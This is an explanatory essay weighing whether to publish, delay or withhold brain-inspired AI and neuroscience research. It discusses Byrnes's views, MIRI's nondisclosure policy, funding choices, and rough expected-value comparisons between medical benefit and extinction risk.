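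Open publication lets strangers find mistakes. A small trusted circle can provide some of the same scrutiny. Before Byrnes published his essays on social drives, a colleague, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in an early draft, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them completely. But readers found further gaps after publication, and people in a trusted circle may share the author's blind spots. Openness also helps safety researchers who need to know what kind of learning system to prepare for. Researchers who improve AI already share results widely and learn quickly from experiments, so safety researchers who hide their work from each other may fall further behind.

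The main argument for restraint is that nobody can take back an idea once others know it. Byrnes thinks this matters especially for brain-like AGI because he expects it to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method became known, and governments couldn't control this by monitoring large data centres.

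*Foom & Doom 1* also describes a "neuroscience overhang", in which people will be able to draw on about 100,000 existing papers for the details once they understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out. This is in tension with Byrnes's practice of publishing the broad picture and holding back the details. If the details are mostly in print already, the missing outline is the dangerous part. He could answer that he has published where the learner is and what it is for, but not how it works. That distinction is reasonable, though he is not certain how to apply it either. He told the same reader that he thinks his big-picture writing pushes things in the right direction, "but who knows".

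Delayed release sounds like a sensible compromise, and a short calculation shows when it is one. Suppose other researchers would rediscover and publish a result at a constant rate of r per year. If its discoverer holds it back for d years, the result becomes public later by an average of:

(1 − e⁻ʳᵈ)/r years

If many laboratories are close behind and r is 2, a one-year hold delays the result by about five months, and permanent silence would delay it by six. If hardly anyone else is working on the problem and r is 0.1, a one-year hold delays it by about eleven months, but permanent silence would delay it by ten years. A temporary hold is therefore nearly as effective as silence for a result that others are about to find, but much less effective for a surprising one. The discoverer seldom knows r, and is likely to underestimate it when rivals are also keeping quiet.

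Delaying publication is more useful if safety researchers see the result in the meantime. A larger group is less likely to miss something but more likely to leak the result, so the laboratory has to decide how many researchers to include.

A sealed project takes this difficulty to the extreme. Byrnes thinks a group could slow the arrival of superintelligence only if it had a large lead and excellent secrecy, and spent its lead on step-by-step testing. He expects this to gain months at best. If the method leaked, others would race ahead and leave no time for anything else. If it didn't leak, outsiders couldn't evaluate the risk, most alignment researchers couldn't work on the actual system, and society couldn't prepare for it. Secrecy also hides mistakes and misconduct inside the project, including a decision to use the system for the group's own advantage. A small team deciding what to do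 about a single finding couldn't realistically run a sealed project anyway, since that would take years of funding and staff.

These considerations favour different rules for different results. Work on reward functions and social drives benefits most from openness, unless it concerns drives such as curiosity that would also make a learner more capable. A working account of how the cortex learns is the strongest candidate for withholding, though few researchers will ever have one. Results with a medical use fall in between. A team could publish evidence that a treatment helps with epilepsy while holding back code that reproduces the underlying learning rule, but this won't work if the rule is the only explanation of why the treatment is safe.

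### People and funders who have held back

Byrnes already practises some restraint. When a reader asked whether he had tried a neuroscientist's published simulation code, he said that he hadn't had time and that he wasn't inclined to help reverse-engineer the neocortex until there was a better plan for "what if we succeed". He still reads papers about how the neocortex works, to check that his own picture isn't badly wrong.

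The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted an organisation-wide nondisclosure policy in 2018. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes MIRI's announcement that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. The policy covered alignment research in general, not neuroscience. It shows that researchers will accept such a rule, but outsiders can't tell whether it delayed anything, because they don't know what MIRI withheld.

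No foundation seems to have publicly said that it turned down a neuroscience proposal because the work might speed up AI. Some may have done so privately, since foundations reject most proposals and seldom explain why. In most of the public examples, funders supported the research. Open Philanthropy, for years one of the main funders of work on AI risk, supported staff and students in MIT's Synthetic Neurobiology Group, the laboratory that invented the tissue-expansion technique now used in brain mapping. Its largest concern about the gift was that its decision to evaluate the proposal had relied strongly on one person's recommendation instead of a systematic process, not that the work might affect AI.

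### The costs of discouragement

The most obvious harm from discouraging this research would be to patients. Astera says its research on perception could lead to a visual prosthesis that gives blind people vivid, natural sight instead of a few pixels. Mineault and colleagues expect NeuroAI to bring new neurotechnologies to patients sooner and to help with neurological conditions.

Whether the foundation should still refuse the cortex project depends on how much it believes the earlier arrival of brain-like AGI would raise the risk of extinction. For a rough comparison, suppose the project would bring an epilepsy treatment forward by four months for a million people. With k at 0.1, each of them gains 0.4 months of better health, or about 33,000 years in total. Suppose also that each month by which brain-like AGI arrives sooner adds one in a million to the chance that it kills everyone. Bringing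 AGI forward by the same 0.4 months then adds 3,200 expected deaths among 8 billion people. If each victim loses 40 years, that is 128,000 years of life, and the foundation should refuse. If the added risk per month is one in ten million, the loss is about 13,000 years, and it should fund the project. Because k scales the benefit and the harm equally, its value doesn't affect which is larger.

The break-even risk is about one in four million per month, and nobody can estimate the true figure that precisely. The comparison also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for refusing, and any chance that brain-like AGI would cure diseases or replace something more dangerous, which would weaken it. People who think AGI poses a substantial risk will usually conclude that this risk outweighs the medical gain, but they should say openly that they are asking patients to wait.

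Moving funding from research on the cortex to research on the steering circuits behind our drives would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression can be seen as failures of the brain's internal teaching, so research on these circuits could help with all three. But he thinks testing the theory would require large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years. Treatments for these conditions also wouldn't help people who need the visual prosthesis.

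A second objection is that discouragement would do little to stop privately funded research. If nine foundations refuse a good cortex proposal, a tenth may still fund it, and if all ten refuse, a company may hire the team. Government is unlikely to help. Byrnes thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code online, and he considers regulation of that activity too unlikely to be worth discussing.

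Public campaigns against AGI can make matters worse by Byrnes's standards. *Foom & Doom 1* complains that they concentrate on language models, which lets people working on more dangerous alternatives present themselves as allies. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of in this group already describes their work in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He believes they are sincere but mistaken. McCaleb's case for Astera combines arguments about capability and safety, citing both the abilities that current AI lacks and its unsolved safety problems. Anyone who wants to discourage brain-like learners therefore has to object to them specifically, because a general warning about language models may direct more money to brain-like learners.

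Persuasion may have more effect on the researchers themselves. QOSHE reports that Astera can't match the pay at OpenAI and the big technology companies, so it looks for people who believe in its mission. Such people may care what their colleagues think of it. But those most easily persuaded to leave are probably the ones who would have raised concerns. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 30 researchers would object if it enlarged a dangerous agent, and discouragement drives out 6 of those 10 and 2 of the other 20. If the laboratory replaces all 8 with people who wouldn't object, it still has 30 researchers, but only 4 who would object.

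Something similar has happened at the companies that build language models. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned because he thought the companies put beating their competitors ahead of safety. His resignation gave the public a warning from someone who had seen the work, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer researcher who would object from inside. Whether resigning is worthwhile depends on how much influence the objector has inside the company. A junior researcher at a large company may achieve more by leaving, but the person who designs the reward function in a team of 30 probably shouldn't leave.

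Those who discourage research may also be wrong about which work is dangerous. Byrnes observes that practically everyone who works on safe AGI thinks many others in the field are making things worse, and that those others probably think the same about him, so some of them must be wrong. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges whether a grant will help or harm safety 60% of the time. Out of ten proposals with equal stakes, the reviewer gets six right and four wrong, a net gain of only two correct decisions. Accuracy is likely to be better for extreme cases. A funder with this record could refuse a proposal to turn the cortex's learning algorithm into working code, seek out proposals on social drives, and judge most of the rest on ordinary scientific grounds.
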